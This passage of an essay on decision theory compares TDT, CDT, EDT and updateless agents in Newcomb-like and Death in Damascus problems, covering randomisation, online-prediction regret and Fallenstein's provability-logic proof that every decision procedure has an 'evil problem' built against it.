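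The remaining worry is that TDT agents might stop cooperating with their copies in the prisoner's dilemma if they treated every small difference in code as important. In that game, each of two players gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The commenter who invented Alice and Bob thinks they can avoid this problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of them faces a twin whose code has a different comment, so their situations are alike and they reach the same answer. In Problem 1, the simulated Alice faces an exact copy of herself and Bob does not, so the two have different inputs.

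*Problematic Problems for TDT* asks whether a TDT agent that expected such problems would want to modify itself into a CDT agent. If Omega simulates an unmodified TDT agent, an agent that has already changed its code differs from the simulated one and gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. If the simulation begins earlier and includes the chance to change, the simulated agent also changes and takes both boxes, so the real agent finds box B empty.

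Omega does not even have to single out TDT. In a version suggested by a commenter on *Sneaky Strategies for TDT*, Omega tosses a fair coin and simulates a CDT agent or a TDT agent accordingly. The simulated CDT agent takes both boxes, so box B is full only when Omega simulates TDT. The average payoffs are:

- TDT, taking only box B: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000
- CDT, taking both: 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $1,001,000 = $501,000

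(The comment gives $500,500 for TDT, apparently by mistake.) A TDT agent that took both boxes would get $1,000, because its simulated counterpart would also take both. More generally, if Omega simulates a TDT agent with probability p, taking only box B gains the TDT agent an expected p × $1,000,000 and costs it the $1,000 in box A. The agent therefore takes only box B whenever p is above one in a thousand, so even a small chance that Omega simulates a TDT agent leaves TDT $1,000 behind CDT.

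### Tracking the agent or a fixed copy

A comment by Nesov under *Problematic Problems for TDT* describes a counterpart to these problems that every agent loses. Omega simulates whoever is present and puts $100 in the box that the simulated agent didn't choose. Apart from its lack of costs, this has the same form as the deterministic Death in Damascus. Changing one call turns it into a problem that punishes T:

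```
def tracks_the_agent(agent):        def punishes_T(agent):
    copy = agent(rules)                 copy = T(rules)
    act = agent(rules)                  act = agent(rules)
    if act == copy:                     if act == copy:
        return 0                            return 0
    return 100                          return 100
```

On the left, the copy changes with the agent, so no deterministic agent can win. On the right, the second line always uses T, so the two calls have to agree only when the agent is T.

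The claims that these programs support differ in the order of their quantifiers, the phrases "there is" and "for every":

- There is a problem such that every deterministic agent loses in it.
- For every deterministic procedure T, there is a problem in which T loses and some other agent wins.

One program is enough to establish the first claim, but the second requires a new program for each T. The program on the left cannot establish the second claim because no agent wins in it. A later theorem makes the second claim precise for one class of procedures.

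Three simple agents show how the results vary. Left always takes the left box, and Right always takes the right one. Opposite reads the rules, works out what the copy does, and does the opposite. If it has no answer after a set number of steps, it takes the left box. The table gives each agent's payoff in the three problems built on these agents and in the problem that tracks whichever agent is present.

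| Agent | Built on Left | Built on Right | Built on Opposite | Tracks the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | $0 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Right | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Opposite | $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |

Opposite beats the problems built on Left and Right because it can compute what each of those rules does. In the problem built on Opposite, it has to compute its own choice, which requires computing that choice again, and so on until it runs out of steps and takes the left box. The copy has done the same, so Opposite gets nothing. More computing time would not help, since the copy would have the same extra time.

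Left also gets nothing in the problem built on Opposite. It runs a different procedure and nobody has singled it out, but it takes the same box as the copy. Right wins there without knowing anything about the copy. This holds for any T when there are two acts. If T's copy goes left, the rule "always right" wins, and if the copy goes right, "always left" wins. However sophisticated T is, one of these two rules beats it. With n acts, every constant rule except one wins, so T loses to n − 1 of them. (Another of drnickbone's problems uses ten boxes to defeat a TDT agent that chooses at random.)

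The copy can also be another player in an ordinary-looking game. *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* describes a game in which two players each name a whole number of dollars, at least 1. Each player gets the amount they named if the total is $10 or less, and otherwise both get nothing. Against an opponent that follows LDT, a rock with "$9" painted on it gets $9, because the opponent's best reply is $1. An LDT agent playing against its own copy can expect $5 at most, since the two are in the same position and can get at most $10 between them.

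This game is harder to classify because the opponent responds to how the player chose its number. If an agent turned itself into a $9 rock to exploit the opponent, the opponent would refuse to give in. Only a rock that was never an agent gets the $9. A commenter objects that the payoffs therefore depend on the player's algorithm as well as its choice.

The last column of the table matches the diagonal of the first three because each agent gets the same payoff in the problem built on it as in the problem that tracks whoever is present. This is true of any deterministic T, since putting T in the slot of either program sends both calls to T and makes the payoff 0. T may choose different boxes in the two problems, because it reads different rules, but it loses either way. If the acts had different costs, as in Death in Damascus, T's payoffs would be equal only if it chose equally costly acts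 in both problems.

T's own result therefore can't show which problem it was in. To find out, we have to put other agents in the slot. A penalty on identity also makes T lose, so the comparison needs both an agent that acts like T without running T and an agent that acts differently:

| In the slot | Penalty on T's identity | Penalty on T's output | Tracks the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | loses | loses | loses |
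| Another agent, same act as T | wins | loses | loses |
| Another agent, different act | wins | wins | loses |

In Discrimination, for example, a CDT agent takes both boxes just as a TDT agent does but gets $1,000,000 more, which shows that the problem penalizes the TDT agent for its identity. In the problem built on Opposite, Left gets no more than Opposite does, and only Right's $100 shows that the prize could be won. If we tested only agents that act like T, we could not distinguish a penalty on T's output from a problem that nobody can win.

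## What changes when the agent can choose at random

The proof that no deterministic agent can win in Death in Damascus relies on Death's copy of the agent giving the same answer as the agent. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin may break this match, depending on what Death can foresee. To show this, we can let the program give the agent a string of random digits along with the rules:

```
def world(agent):
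    prediction = agent(rules, digits_1)    # the entry in the book
    act = agent(rules, digits_2)           # the choice
    if act == prediction:
        return 0
    return 1000
```

If the two strings are identical, both calls return the same city and the agent dies, even if its choices look random. If the program draws the strings independently, an agent that picks each city half the time survives half the time.

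Identical strings make the agent's coin pseudorandom, which is Soares and Levinstein's term for a mental coin that Death can predict but the agent cannot. *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (Plommer 2015) distinguishes predictors that foresee the act itself from those that foresee only the probability of each act. A fair coin gives the agent an even chance of escaping a Death who knows only the probabilities, but no chance of escaping one who knows the act.

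A pseudorandom coin sends the agent to each city half the time, and each city is safe half the time, but the city the coin picks is never safe. It is easy to overrate such a coin, and Plommer illustrates the mistake with a bet about two brothers from an animal shelter. Tom and Tim are both cats or both dogs, with equal probability. An even-money bet that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is a bet that he is a dog. But someone who must bet that Tim is a dog if Tom is a cat, and a cat if Tom is a dog, always loses.

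### Buying a coin from a merchant

Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) adds a merchant to the story. For a small fee, the merchant lets the agent choose its city by flipping a truly random coin. Death can foresee whether the agent will accept the offer, but not how the coin will land. In Soares and Levinstein's version, Random Coin, survival is worth $1,000, travel is free, and the coin costs $1. If the agent doesn't buy the coin, Death predicts its destination perfectly.

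| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $1,000 | $0 |
| Buy the coin (average) | $499 | $499 |

EDT and FDT agents expect $0 from either city, because Death will be there, and $499 from the coin, so they buy the coin. Once the merchant offers it, Death in Damascus is therefore no longer a problem that every agent loses. The agent's decision to buy is still predictable, but only the coin's result needs to be unpredictable.

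On the critics' analysis, a CDT agent does not buy. Let q be its probability that Death is in Damascus. It values the three acts as follows:

- Staying: (1 − q) × $1,000
- Fleeing: q × $1,000
- Buying the coin: ½ × (1 − q) × $1,000 + ½ × q × $1,000 − $1 = $499

The values of staying and fleeing always add up to $1,000, so whatever q is, at least one of them is $500 or more and looks better than the coin. The same is true for any fee above zero, because the agent values the coin at the average of the two cities minus the fee, and an average can't exceed the larger value. The agent therefore refuses the coin and dies with $0, although accepting it would have yielded $499 on average.

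This analysis may not apply to every causal theory. Soares and Levinstein direct it at Joyce's and Arntzenius's versions, and allow that another version might recommend the coin. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, warns more generally against speaking of CDT as a single theory. Causal theorists agree on Newcomb's problem, but by his count they give four different answers to problems where each of two acts looks best to an agent that expects to take it.

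### Replies on behalf of CDT

One reply is that a CDT agent doesn't need to buy a coin, because whatever breaks the tie at the end of its deliberation already looks random to it. The philosopher William Harper described such an agent as having reasoned itself into becoming a chance device. If Death can't predict how the tie will break, the agent gets the benefit of a coin without paying for one.

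Schwarz, in a blog post that is also called *Dicing with death*, works through the possibilities. With the sums from Random Coin, his average payoffs are:

| What Death can foresee | CDT agent, undecided between the cities | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-breaker | $500 | $499 |
| Only the coin | $500 | $0 |
| Only the tie-breaker | $0 | $499 |
| Both | $0 | $0 |

The CDT agent does better in the top two rows, but only if the EDT agent can't leave its own choice to a similar tie-breaker. If it could, it would expect $500 and save the dollar as well.

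Ahmed's case is the third row. Schwarz's objection to Joyce's equilibrium applies there too, so CDT does not really recommend indecision. The agent cannot settle on buying the coin either. If it were sure of buying, it would think Death equally likely to be in either city, so going straight to Aleppo would seem to offer the same chance of survival for $1 less. CDT therefore endorses none of the options. One fallback rule that Schwarz considers ranks each decision by how well the agent expects to do after making that decision. The coin then comes first, with $499 against $0 for either city, so an agent following a causal theory with this rule would buy it.

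Schwarz also doubts that trading for the coin is obviously the right choice. Suppose the merchant wants the agent's arms in exchange. An EDT agent still makes the trade if it prefers an even chance of living without arms to certain death. But an agent that is sure it will make the trade can reason that going straight to Aleppo offers the same even chance and lets it keep its arms. A functional theorist would answer that Death foresees the choice of any agent that acts on this reasoning.

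In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu (2018) questions whether Death could have the powers that Ahmed gives him, and asks how Death could know how the agent's deliberation will end if the agent can't. Lu considers two explanations. Death might extrapolate from the agent's past behaviour, but the agent has never faced this choice before. Or he might simulate the agent's reasoning, but the simulation would reach the same tie and stop there. This second objection works only if the simulation leaves out whatever breaks the tie. In a deterministic agent, the tie-breaker is part of the agent, so a complete copy would include it, just as both calls in the program can receive the same digits.

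Even if Death does have these powers, Lu thinks CDT is right to refuse the coin, and compares two penalty kicks. In both, the goalkeeper saves 99% of shots, and the kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of the kick but leaves a small scar. In the first, the goalkeeper reads the kicker's movements during the run-up, so the kicker should use the gadget. In the second, the goalkeeper picks a side when the kicker steps onto the pitch and then shuts his eyes. Lu holds that the gadget is useless here, because it can't change which way the goalkeeper will dive. The comparison won't persuade an evidential or functional theorist, because the second kick raises the same disagreement as before. If the goalkeeper still saves 99% of ordinary kicks with his eyes shut, kickers who use the gadget score half the time and the rest score once in a hundred.

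### More places to hide

With more than two cities, randomising helps more. Suppose there are n cities and travel is free. The agent chooses a city at random, and Death knows the probability of each city but not the result of the draw, so he should wait at the most likely one. The n probabilities add up to 1, so the largest is at least 1/n, and Death finds the agent at least that often. The agent's chance of surviving is therefore at most 1 − 1/n, which it reaches only by making every city equally likely. That chance is 50% with two cities, 90% with ten and 99% with a hundred. If Death can foresee the draw, the agent's chance is zero however many cities there are.

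The agent's best chance of escaping is the same if Death simulates the agent once, using his own random digits, and goes wherever the simulated agent goes. He then finds the agent with probability p₁² + … + pₙ², which is also at least 1/n and equals 1/n only when all the probabilities are equal.

In the version where survival is worth $1,000,000 and the journey costs $1,000, an agent that tosses a fair coin gets $499,500 on average wherever Death goes, provided Death knows only the odds. In the deterministic version, a CDT agent at Joyce's equilibrium expects the same amount from each city, but it always dies. Its estimate would be correct if it chose by tossing a fair coin that Death could not see.

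### A problem that defeats randomisers

A forum contributor's comment that randomising is the answer to such problems is right only while most of the options are safe. In Problem 2, which drnickbone posted together with Problem 1, only one option wins. There are ten boxes, and the agent may take one. Omega has simulated a TDT agent on this problem many times to learn how likely it is to take each box, and has put $1,000,000 in the box it is least likely to take. If several boxes tie, the money goes in the one with the lowest number. As a program:

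```
def least_likely_box(agent, simulated):
    odds = chances(simulated, rules)         # one probability per box
    prize_box = odds.index(min(odds)) + 1    # ties go to the lowest number
    if agent(rules) == prize_box:
        return 1000000
    return 0
```

In drnickbone's problem, `simulated` is always TDT. We can also build a version where `simulated` is whichever agent is present.

An agent that picks boxes with the same probabilities as its simulation has at most a 1/n chance of winning, where n is the number of boxes. If every box had a probability above 1/n, the total would exceed 1, so the least likely box has a probability of at most 1/n. Omega puts the money in that box, and the agent takes it with exactly that probability. The agent reaches 1/n only if it makes all the boxes equally likely, and Omega then breaks the tie by putting the money in box 1.

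| Agent | Omega simulates whoever is present | Omega simulates TDT |
|---|---|---|
| TDT, choosing uniformly | 10% | 10% |
| Another agent, choosing uniformly | 10% | 10% |
| Always box 1 | 0% | 100% |
| Always box 2 | 0% | 0% |

When Omega simulates whichever agent is present, no agent can win more than 10% of the time. An agent that always takes box 1, for example, finds that the money is in box 2. When Omega simulates TDT, the 10% ceiling applies to the TDT agent, which does best by choosing uniformly at random. Any other agent can work this out, take box 1 and be certain to win. An agent that runs different code but chooses as TDT does fares no better than TDT, as the second row of the table shows, so the penalty depends on the agent's output rather than its code. The gap grows as boxes are added. With 1,000 boxes, a TDT agent wins an average of once in a thousand attempts, while other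 agents can still win every time.

The result depends on the rule for ties. If Omega settled ties by a secret fair draw, the TDT agent would still choose uniformly, the money would be equally likely to be in any of the ten boxes, and every agent would win 10% of the time. To punish a procedure that randomises, Omega has to put the prize somewhere that other agents can predict.

TDT agents might escape if each one had a random bit in its source code that determined whether it took box 1 or box 2. If Omega simulated a box-1 agent, the money would go in box 2, and if it simulated a box-2 agent, the money would go in box 1. A TDT agent would then win whenever its bit differed from the simulated agent's, which is half the time. The ceiling doesn't rule this out because the two agents no longer have the same odds of choosing each box. But Omega can defeat the scheme by simulating agents of both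 types and combining the results. Boxes 1 and 2 would then each have a 50% chance of being chosen, so the money would go in box 3 and no TDT agent would win.

### Nozick's rule about coin-flippers

A problem can also penalise randomising. In a note to his 1969 paper, Nozick added that if the predictor expects the agent to randomise consciously, for instance by flipping a coin, it leaves box B empty. An agent that flips a fair coin to decide whether to take one box or both therefore gets $0 or $1,000 with equal probability, for an average of $500.

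We can call this a penalty on method, because the payoff is lowered by how the agent arrived at its act. It isn't a penalty on identity, since an agent with any procedure can avoid it by not flipping a coin. It isn't a penalty on output either, since a coin-flipper that happens to take only box B gets nothing, whereas an agent that settled on box B gets $1,000,000 for the same act. It resembles the harsher Alphabetical Box, in which the superintelligence also monitored how the agent reasoned.

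*When to take one box, when to take two* calls the restriction unmotivated and compares it to leaving box B empty for anyone whose deliberation involves logarithms. But the restriction does close a loophole. Suppose the predictor fills box B whenever the agent is more likely than not to take only that box. An agent that takes only box B with probability 0.51 always finds it full, and also gets the $1,000 in box A 49% of the time. It averages $1,000,490, which is more than the $1,000,000 an agent gets by reliably taking one box.

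Randomising also complicates the idea of an accurate predictor. The same paper describes a case in which half of all participants take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the groups apart is right 80% of the time. But a participant who knows she is in the first group can infer that box B is full, whatever she ends up choosing. Her final choice then gives no evidence about its contents, so EDT's usual reason for leaving box A behind no longer applies.

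The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a rule that avoids the penalty. If the predictor expects the agent to take only box B with probability p, it fills the box with probability p. The agent's average payoff is then p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which is highest when p is 1. This rule closes the loophole, and the payoff depends on the agent's odds, however it produces them. EDT still recommends p = 1, and CDT still recommends p = 0.

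### Forecasting against an adversary

Computer scientists study a similar contest in the theory of online prediction. In each of N rounds, a forecaster predicts 0 or 1, and an adversary then reveals the outcome. If the forecaster is deterministic and the adversary knows its program, the adversary can work out each forecast and choose the opposite outcome, so that the forecaster is wrong in every round (Shalev-Shwartz 2008, *Online Prediction*).

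One constant forecaster always predicts 0, and another always predicts 1. Exactly one of them is wrong in each round, so together they make N errors on the sequence, and the better one makes at most N/2. A forecaster's regret is its number of errors minus that of the better constant forecaster on the same sequence. The deterministic forecaster makes N errors, so its regret is at least N − N/2 = N/2. Thomas Cover published this result in the 1960s.

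Regret compares the forecasters on a sequence that the adversary built against only one of them. The constant forecasters do well for the same reason that other agents win in a problem that contains a copy of T. If "always 0" were playing instead, the adversary would reveal a 1 every time, and "always 0" would also be wrong in all N rounds. So every deterministic agent loses this contest if the adversary responds to whoever is playing, but if we keep the sequence fixed and change the player, it becomes a problem that punishes one procedure.

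A forecaster can keep its regret low by choosing at random, but flipping a fair coin every round is not enough. If the outcome is always 1, the coin flips are wrong about N/2 times, while "always 1" is never wrong. The forecaster has to favour whichever constant forecast has done better so far, without becoming predictable. Cover's method calculates the best odds in advance for every possible lead and number of rounds remaining. *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* (2022) shows that the method's expected regret is at most √(N/2π) + ½. Over 10,000 rounds, this is about 40 errors, compared with a worst case of at least 5,000 for any deterministic forecaster.

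No forecaster can do much better than this. Suppose the adversary chooses each outcome by flipping a fair coin, so that every forecaster makes N/2 errors on average. The gap between the two constant forecasters' error counts is then a random walk that moves up or down by one each round. The better of the two forecasters makes N/2 errors minus half the size of this gap. For large N, half the gap's size averages about √(N/(2π)), which *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice* (2014) identifies as the optimal regret.

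All this depends on hiding the draws from the adversary. According to *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018), the adversary may know the forecaster's probabilities in every round, but if it also knows the result of each draw in advance, Cover's impossibility result applies again.

### Learning from repeated encounters

A learner that faces Death every day might discover the value of randomising from experience. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies whether common learning algorithms do so. It defines a Newcomblike decision process, in which rewards can depend on both the learner's action and its policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. The learners in the paper estimate the reward from each action and come to favour the action with the highest estimate.

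In one version of Death in Damascus, survival is worth 10, and Death picks his city with the same probabilities as the learner. A learner that goes to Damascus with probability p gets 10 × 2p(1 − p) on average. This average is 0 if the learner always goes to the same city and reaches its maximum of 5 when p is one half.

Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it uses has the highest expected reward, given that policy. If another action did better, the learner would eventually find this out from its estimates and change its behaviour. They also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists when rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, but a ratifiable policy need not be the best one. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes,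 even though a policy of taking one earns more.

In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability one half, and this is also the best policy. Some learners still can't reach it, such as an epsilon-greedy learner, which takes the action with the highest estimate except in a small and shrinking share of trials, when it tries something else. It never gives both cities equal odds, so if it keeps exploring it can't settle on any policy. Even if it ends up spending half its days in each city, it dies on almost all of them, because on any given day it is nearly certain to choose one particular city and Death knows which.

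Softmax learners give higher odds to actions that look better and become more decisive over time, so they can keep choosing each city some of the time. Bell and colleagues tested them on a variant in which dying in Aleppo is worth 5. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. The learners reliably found it if they became decisive slowly enough.

This doesn't work in every problem. Bell and colleagues construct one with three actions, the Repellor Problem, whose only ratifiable policy is to choose uniformly. When a softmax learner comes close to that policy, its own updates tend to push it away, and they prove that it almost surely never settles. Simulations suggest similar behaviour in a version of rock-paper-scissors where the opponent copies the learner's probabilities and a loss subtracts ten times as much reward as a win adds. In that game,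 epsilon-greedy learners kept switching between actions in increasingly long cycles.

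## The proof that every decision procedure has a problem built against it

Short programs like those above suggest that any deterministic procedure loses to some rival in a problem that contains a copy of it. But a program that searches for proofs might run forever, and then neither it nor its copy returns an act. It is also unclear exactly which methods count as procedures. Benya Fallenstein, co-author of *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, dealt with both difficulties by restating drnickbone's informal argument in mathematical logic. Fallenstein's theorem covers every procedure T that this logic can express. For each T there is a problem, which Fallenstein calls T's evil problem, in which T gets only the second-best outcome and a simple rival gets the best, although any two agents that take the same act get the same outcome.

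### What the box means

The theorem uses provability logic, which logicians have studied since the early 1970s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*. This logic adds one symbol, a box, to the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not". The box means "it is provable in Peano arithmetic that", where Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs can be coded as numbers, so PA can also prove facts about what a program does.

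| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ⊤ and ⊥ | a statement that is always true, and one that is always false |
| ¬X | X is false |
| X → Y | if X, then Y |
| X ↔ Y | X and Y are both true or both false |
| □X | PA proves X |
| □⊥ | PA proves a contradiction |
| ¬□⊥ | PA is consistent |

The last line is true but not provable. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, in which case it proves everything. Like Fallenstein, we assume that whatever PA proves is true.

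Slepnev's agent looked for proofs up to some maximum length. A box stands for a search with no maximum, which no real machine could carry out, because the search would run forever if there were no proof. But the logic is easy to work with. Fallenstein's *A primer on provability logic* explains that a computer can decide whether any formula is a theorem of the logic. The theorems are exactly the formulas that PA proves no matter which arithmetical statements replace their variables.

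### Agents and problems as lists

An agent with m available acts is represented by a list of formulas A = (A₁, …, Aₘ), where Aᵢ means that the agent takes act i. The logic must be able to prove that exactly one of these formulas is true. The outcomes form a similar list, U = (U₁, …, Uₙ), ranked from best to worst. The ranking gives only their order, so the best outcome may be worth one dollar more than the second best, or a million dollars more.

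A decision problem, written P(a), is a list of outcomes with slots for an agent's acts. In the earlier program for Newcomb's problem, act 1 is taking only box B and act 2 is taking both boxes. The agent gets $1,000,000 if it takes act 1 and $1,000 if it takes act 2, so P₁(a) is a₁ and P₂(a) is a₂.

A decision procedure is a list of acts with slots for outcomes, written T(u), but its slots may appear only inside boxes. A simple example, which we can call Checker, takes act 1 if it is provable that the best outcome will occur, and otherwise takes act 2:

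- T₁(u) = □u₁
- T₂(u) = ¬□u₁

The restriction to boxes corresponds to the earlier rule that a problem may run the agent but the agent may only read the problem's text. Without this restriction, some combinations of procedure and problem would make no sense. Suppose a problem gives the best outcome to agents that take act 2, and an agent takes act 1 exactly when it will get the best outcome. The agent would then take act 1 if and only if it took act 2.

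Checker has no such difficulty with this problem. It takes act 1 if PA proves that it will get the best outcome, which here means that PA proves that it will not take act 1. So we need a formula A₁ for which A₁ ↔ □¬A₁. The formula □⊥ works because it is equivalent to □¬□⊥. If PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, including its own consistency. If it proves its own consistency, then by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Checker therefore takes act 1 only if PA is inconsistent. Since PA is consistent, Checker takes act 2 and gets the best outcome, though PA cannot prove that it does.

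The fixed-point theorem guarantees that if every slot in a list of formulas is inside a box, there is a list without slots that solves the equations, and a computer program can find it. Any two solutions are provably equivalent. To find what T does in P, we put the problem into the procedure and solve A ↔ T(P(A)), where ↔ between two lists means they agree entry by entry. The theorem applies because every slot of T is inside a box, so every mention of the agent's act ends up inside one too. Each procedure therefore takes one definite act in each problem and gets one definite outcome, P(A), which settles the worry about searches that never end.

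### Extensional problems

In an extensional problem, any two agents that take the same act get the same outcome. As a formula, this is:

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))

Fallenstein calls a problem provably extensional if the logic proves this formula. The logic always proves it when the agent's actions appear in P only outside boxes, because the formula then follows from ordinary logic.

Problems that apply □ to the agent's act can fail the condition. Suppose a predictor gives the good outcome only to agents it can prove will take act 1, so P₁(a) is □a₁. One agent takes act 1 unconditionally, so its list is (⊤, ⊥). Another takes act 1 if PA is consistent and act 2 otherwise, so its list is (¬□⊥, □⊥). Both take act 1, but only the unconditional agent gets the good outcome, because PA can't prove that the other takes act 1. Newcomb's problem is therefore extensional if the predictor runs the agent,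 but may not be if the predictor relies on proofs about the agent.

### Building the evil problem

The construction works for any procedure T, provided that there are at least two acts and two outcomes.

1. Define a game F(a, b) between an agent's act a and another act b. The agent gets the best outcome if the acts differ and the second best if they agree. In formulas, F₁(a, b) is ¬(a ↔ b), F₂(a, b) is (a ↔ b), and every lower outcome is ⊥.
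2. Let B be what T does on F(B, B). The definition is circular, since B appears on both sides of B ↔ T(F(B, B)), but the slots of T are all inside boxes, so the fixed-point theorem supplies a solution.
3. Let the evil problem be P(a) = F(a, B). The agent's act goes into the first place, and B stays in the second whoever the agent is.

In this case we can write the solution explicitly. B always agrees with itself, so F(B, B) is equivalent to the list (⊥, ⊤, ⊥, …), in which the second-best outcome is certain. B is therefore whatever T does when it is certain to get the second-best outcome.

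The problem P is provably extensional because a appears in it only outside boxes. B may contain boxes, but it is a fixed list that does not mention the agent in the slot.

We find what T gets by solving A ↔ T(P(A)), which is the same as A ↔ T(F(A, B)). Substituting B for A gives the equation that defined B, so B is a solution. Solutions are unique up to provable equivalence, so T takes the same act as B and gets F(B, B), the second-best outcome.

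For a rival that does better, pick any act that B does not take and consider the procedure that always takes that act. It differs from B, so it gets the best outcome. A slightly cleverer rival takes act 1 unless B takes act 1, in which case it takes act 2. The logic can prove that this rival wins, because its act differs from B's by construction. □

When T is Checker, B is what Checker does when the best outcome is impossible. In that case, Checker takes act 1 if PA proves that the impossible outcome will occur, so B₁ is □⊥ and B₂ is ¬□⊥. PA is consistent, so B is act 2. Checker also takes act 2 and gets the second-best outcome, while a procedure that always takes act 1 gets the best without any reasoning. The statement that "always act 1" wins is equivalent to ¬□⊥, so it is true but PA cannot prove it. Checker relies on proofs in PA, so it cannot establish that act 1 would win.

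### One column and the diagonal

The same game F also gives a problem that every agent loses. Put the agent's own act in both places, to get F(a, a). With three acts, the outcomes of F are:

| Agent's act | Other act is 1 | Other act is 2 | Other act is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | second best | best | best |
| 2 | best | second best | best |
| 3 | best | best | second best |

An evil problem is the column of this table for the act that T takes. It has one bad cell and two good ones, and T ends up in the bad one. F(a, a) is the diagonal, where every cell is second best. The agent's act makes no difference to its outcome, as in Death in Damascus when travel is free, and no act is better than another. Unlike the column, which depends on T, the diagonal is the same for every agent.

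T takes act B in both F(a, a) and the evil problem, because in each all that matters to T is that the second-best outcome is certain. In the earlier programs, a procedure could read the rules and choose one box in the problem that tracked it and another in the problem that punished it. A procedure in provability logic responds only to what is provable about the outcome once its own act has been substituted into the problem, and the two problems are equivalent when T is substituted. So no procedure of this kind could lose in the problem that defeats everyone but win its own evil problem by taking a different act.

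Whether T could have done better in its evil problem depends on how we suppose it acts differently. If we replace T with another agent and keep the problem fixed, we move down the column and find better acts. If we suppose T itself had given another answer, B changes too and we move along the diagonal, where every act is second best. Fallenstein considers evil problems much less troubling on this second supposition. Functional decision theorists used the same supposition to argue that an agent that stayed in Damascus had nothing to regret.

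### What stronger axioms can do

Since every procedure has an evil problem, none can be optimal in every extensional problem. A procedure might still do well in any one problem if it had the right axioms. Fallenstein proved this of modal UDT, a version of updateless decision theory that Slepnev formulated in provability logic. Modal UDT starts with the best outcome, goes through the acts in order looking for a proof that taking the act would bring about that outcome, and takes the first act for which it finds one. If no act provably leads to the best outcome, it tries the second best, and so on. If it finds no proof for any outcome, it takes act 1.

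Take any provably extensional problem. Each act leads to one outcome, whoever takes it. We can write these facts down, one for each act, and let modal UDT use them as axioms in addition to those of PA. It then gets the best outcome that any agent can get in that problem, and the proof has two parts:

- The search stops at the best achievable outcome or earlier. The new axioms state that some act leads to this outcome, and extensionality carries this over to modal UDT, so there is a proof for the search to find.
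- It cannot stop earlier at something better. All the axioms are true, so anything the agent proves is true. If it found a proof that some act would bring a still better outcome, it would take the act and get that outcome, although no agent can.

In Checker's evil problem, the extra axioms amount to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. With this axiom, modal UDT proves that act 1 leads to the best outcome and takes it. Without it, modal UDT does no better than Checker, even though nobody built the problem against modal UDT. It cannot prove that act 1 leads to the best outcome, because that would amount to proving PA's consistency, but it can prove that act 2 leads to the second best. If PA were inconsistent, the first search would succeed and the agent would take act 1. So if the agent takes act 2, PA is consistent, the copy of Checker also takes act 2, and the two acts agree. No other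 proof comes earlier in the search, because the agent would act on it and the outcome would contradict it. Modal UDT therefore takes act 2.

This first result is rather weak, because the axioms specify the outcome of every act. Fallenstein's *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a stronger version, suggested by a reader named Paul, apparently the AI researcher Paul Christiano. If modal UDT's axioms are true and can prove which act any given rival procedure takes in an extensional problem and what outcome it gets, then modal UDT does at least as well as the rival. The agent needs no information about the other acts. Because the problem is extensional, the agent can prove that taking the rival's act would get it the rival's outcome, so its search stops there unless it has already found an outcome at least as good.

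A comment under *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* simplifies the axioms further. A strong enough statement of consistency is sufficient, so the axioms need not mention the problem or the rival. Such statements form the series ¬□⊥, ¬□□⊥, ¬□□□⊥ and so on, each stronger than the one before. The first states that PA is consistent. The second states that PA does not prove its own inconsistency, or equivalently that PA remains consistent when we add the first statement as an axiom. Any formula of provability logic without variables can be proved or refuted once we add a statement far enough along the series to PA, and finitely many such formulas determine what each act leads to in a given problem.

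Fallenstein's negative and positive results fit together because they put "for every" and "there is" in different orders:

- For every provably extensional problem, there is a consistency axiom strong enough to make modal UDT optimal in it.
- For every consistency axiom, there is a provably extensional problem in which modal UDT with that axiom is not optimal.

An agent with a stronger axiom can solve the weaker agent's evil problem, but it is a new procedure and has an evil problem of its own. In that problem, it cannot prove both which act a winning rival takes and that this rival gets the best outcome. For example, it can prove that the cleverer rival wins, but not which act that rival takes. If it could prove both, the stronger version of the positive result would let it do as well as the rival, but it gets only the second-best outcome.

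The positive result depends on the problem being extensional. Two problems in which a predictor relies on proofs show why. In one, the agent gets the good outcome if PA proves that it takes act 1. In the other, it gets the good outcome if PA proves that it takes act 2. Always taking act 1 wins the first problem and always taking act 2 wins the second, but no procedure in provability logic wins both, even though neither problem contains a copy of any procedure. PA can prove that if it were inconsistent, every statement of the form "PA proves X" would be true, so a procedure would take the same act in both problems. To win both, a procedure would need PA to prove that the procedure takes different acts in them. PA could then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

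### Does the rival just compute for longer?

The reader who suggested the stronger result also objected to problems of this kind. In discussing a contest in which a CDT agent beats a UDT agent, he argued that the CDT agent has to think for strictly longer, because it must first work out what the UDT agent does. It would be unsurprising if an agent with eleven years to think outperformed one with ten. The UDT agent could do equally well if we told it what its rival had decided, so the rival's advantage is extra information rather than greater wisdom.

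The objection accurately describes the cleverer rival in Fallenstein's proof, which works out B and then takes a different act, so it does everything T does and one thing more. The objection also describes Opposite, the agent that beat Left and Right by computing their choices but ran out of steps when it faced its own copy.

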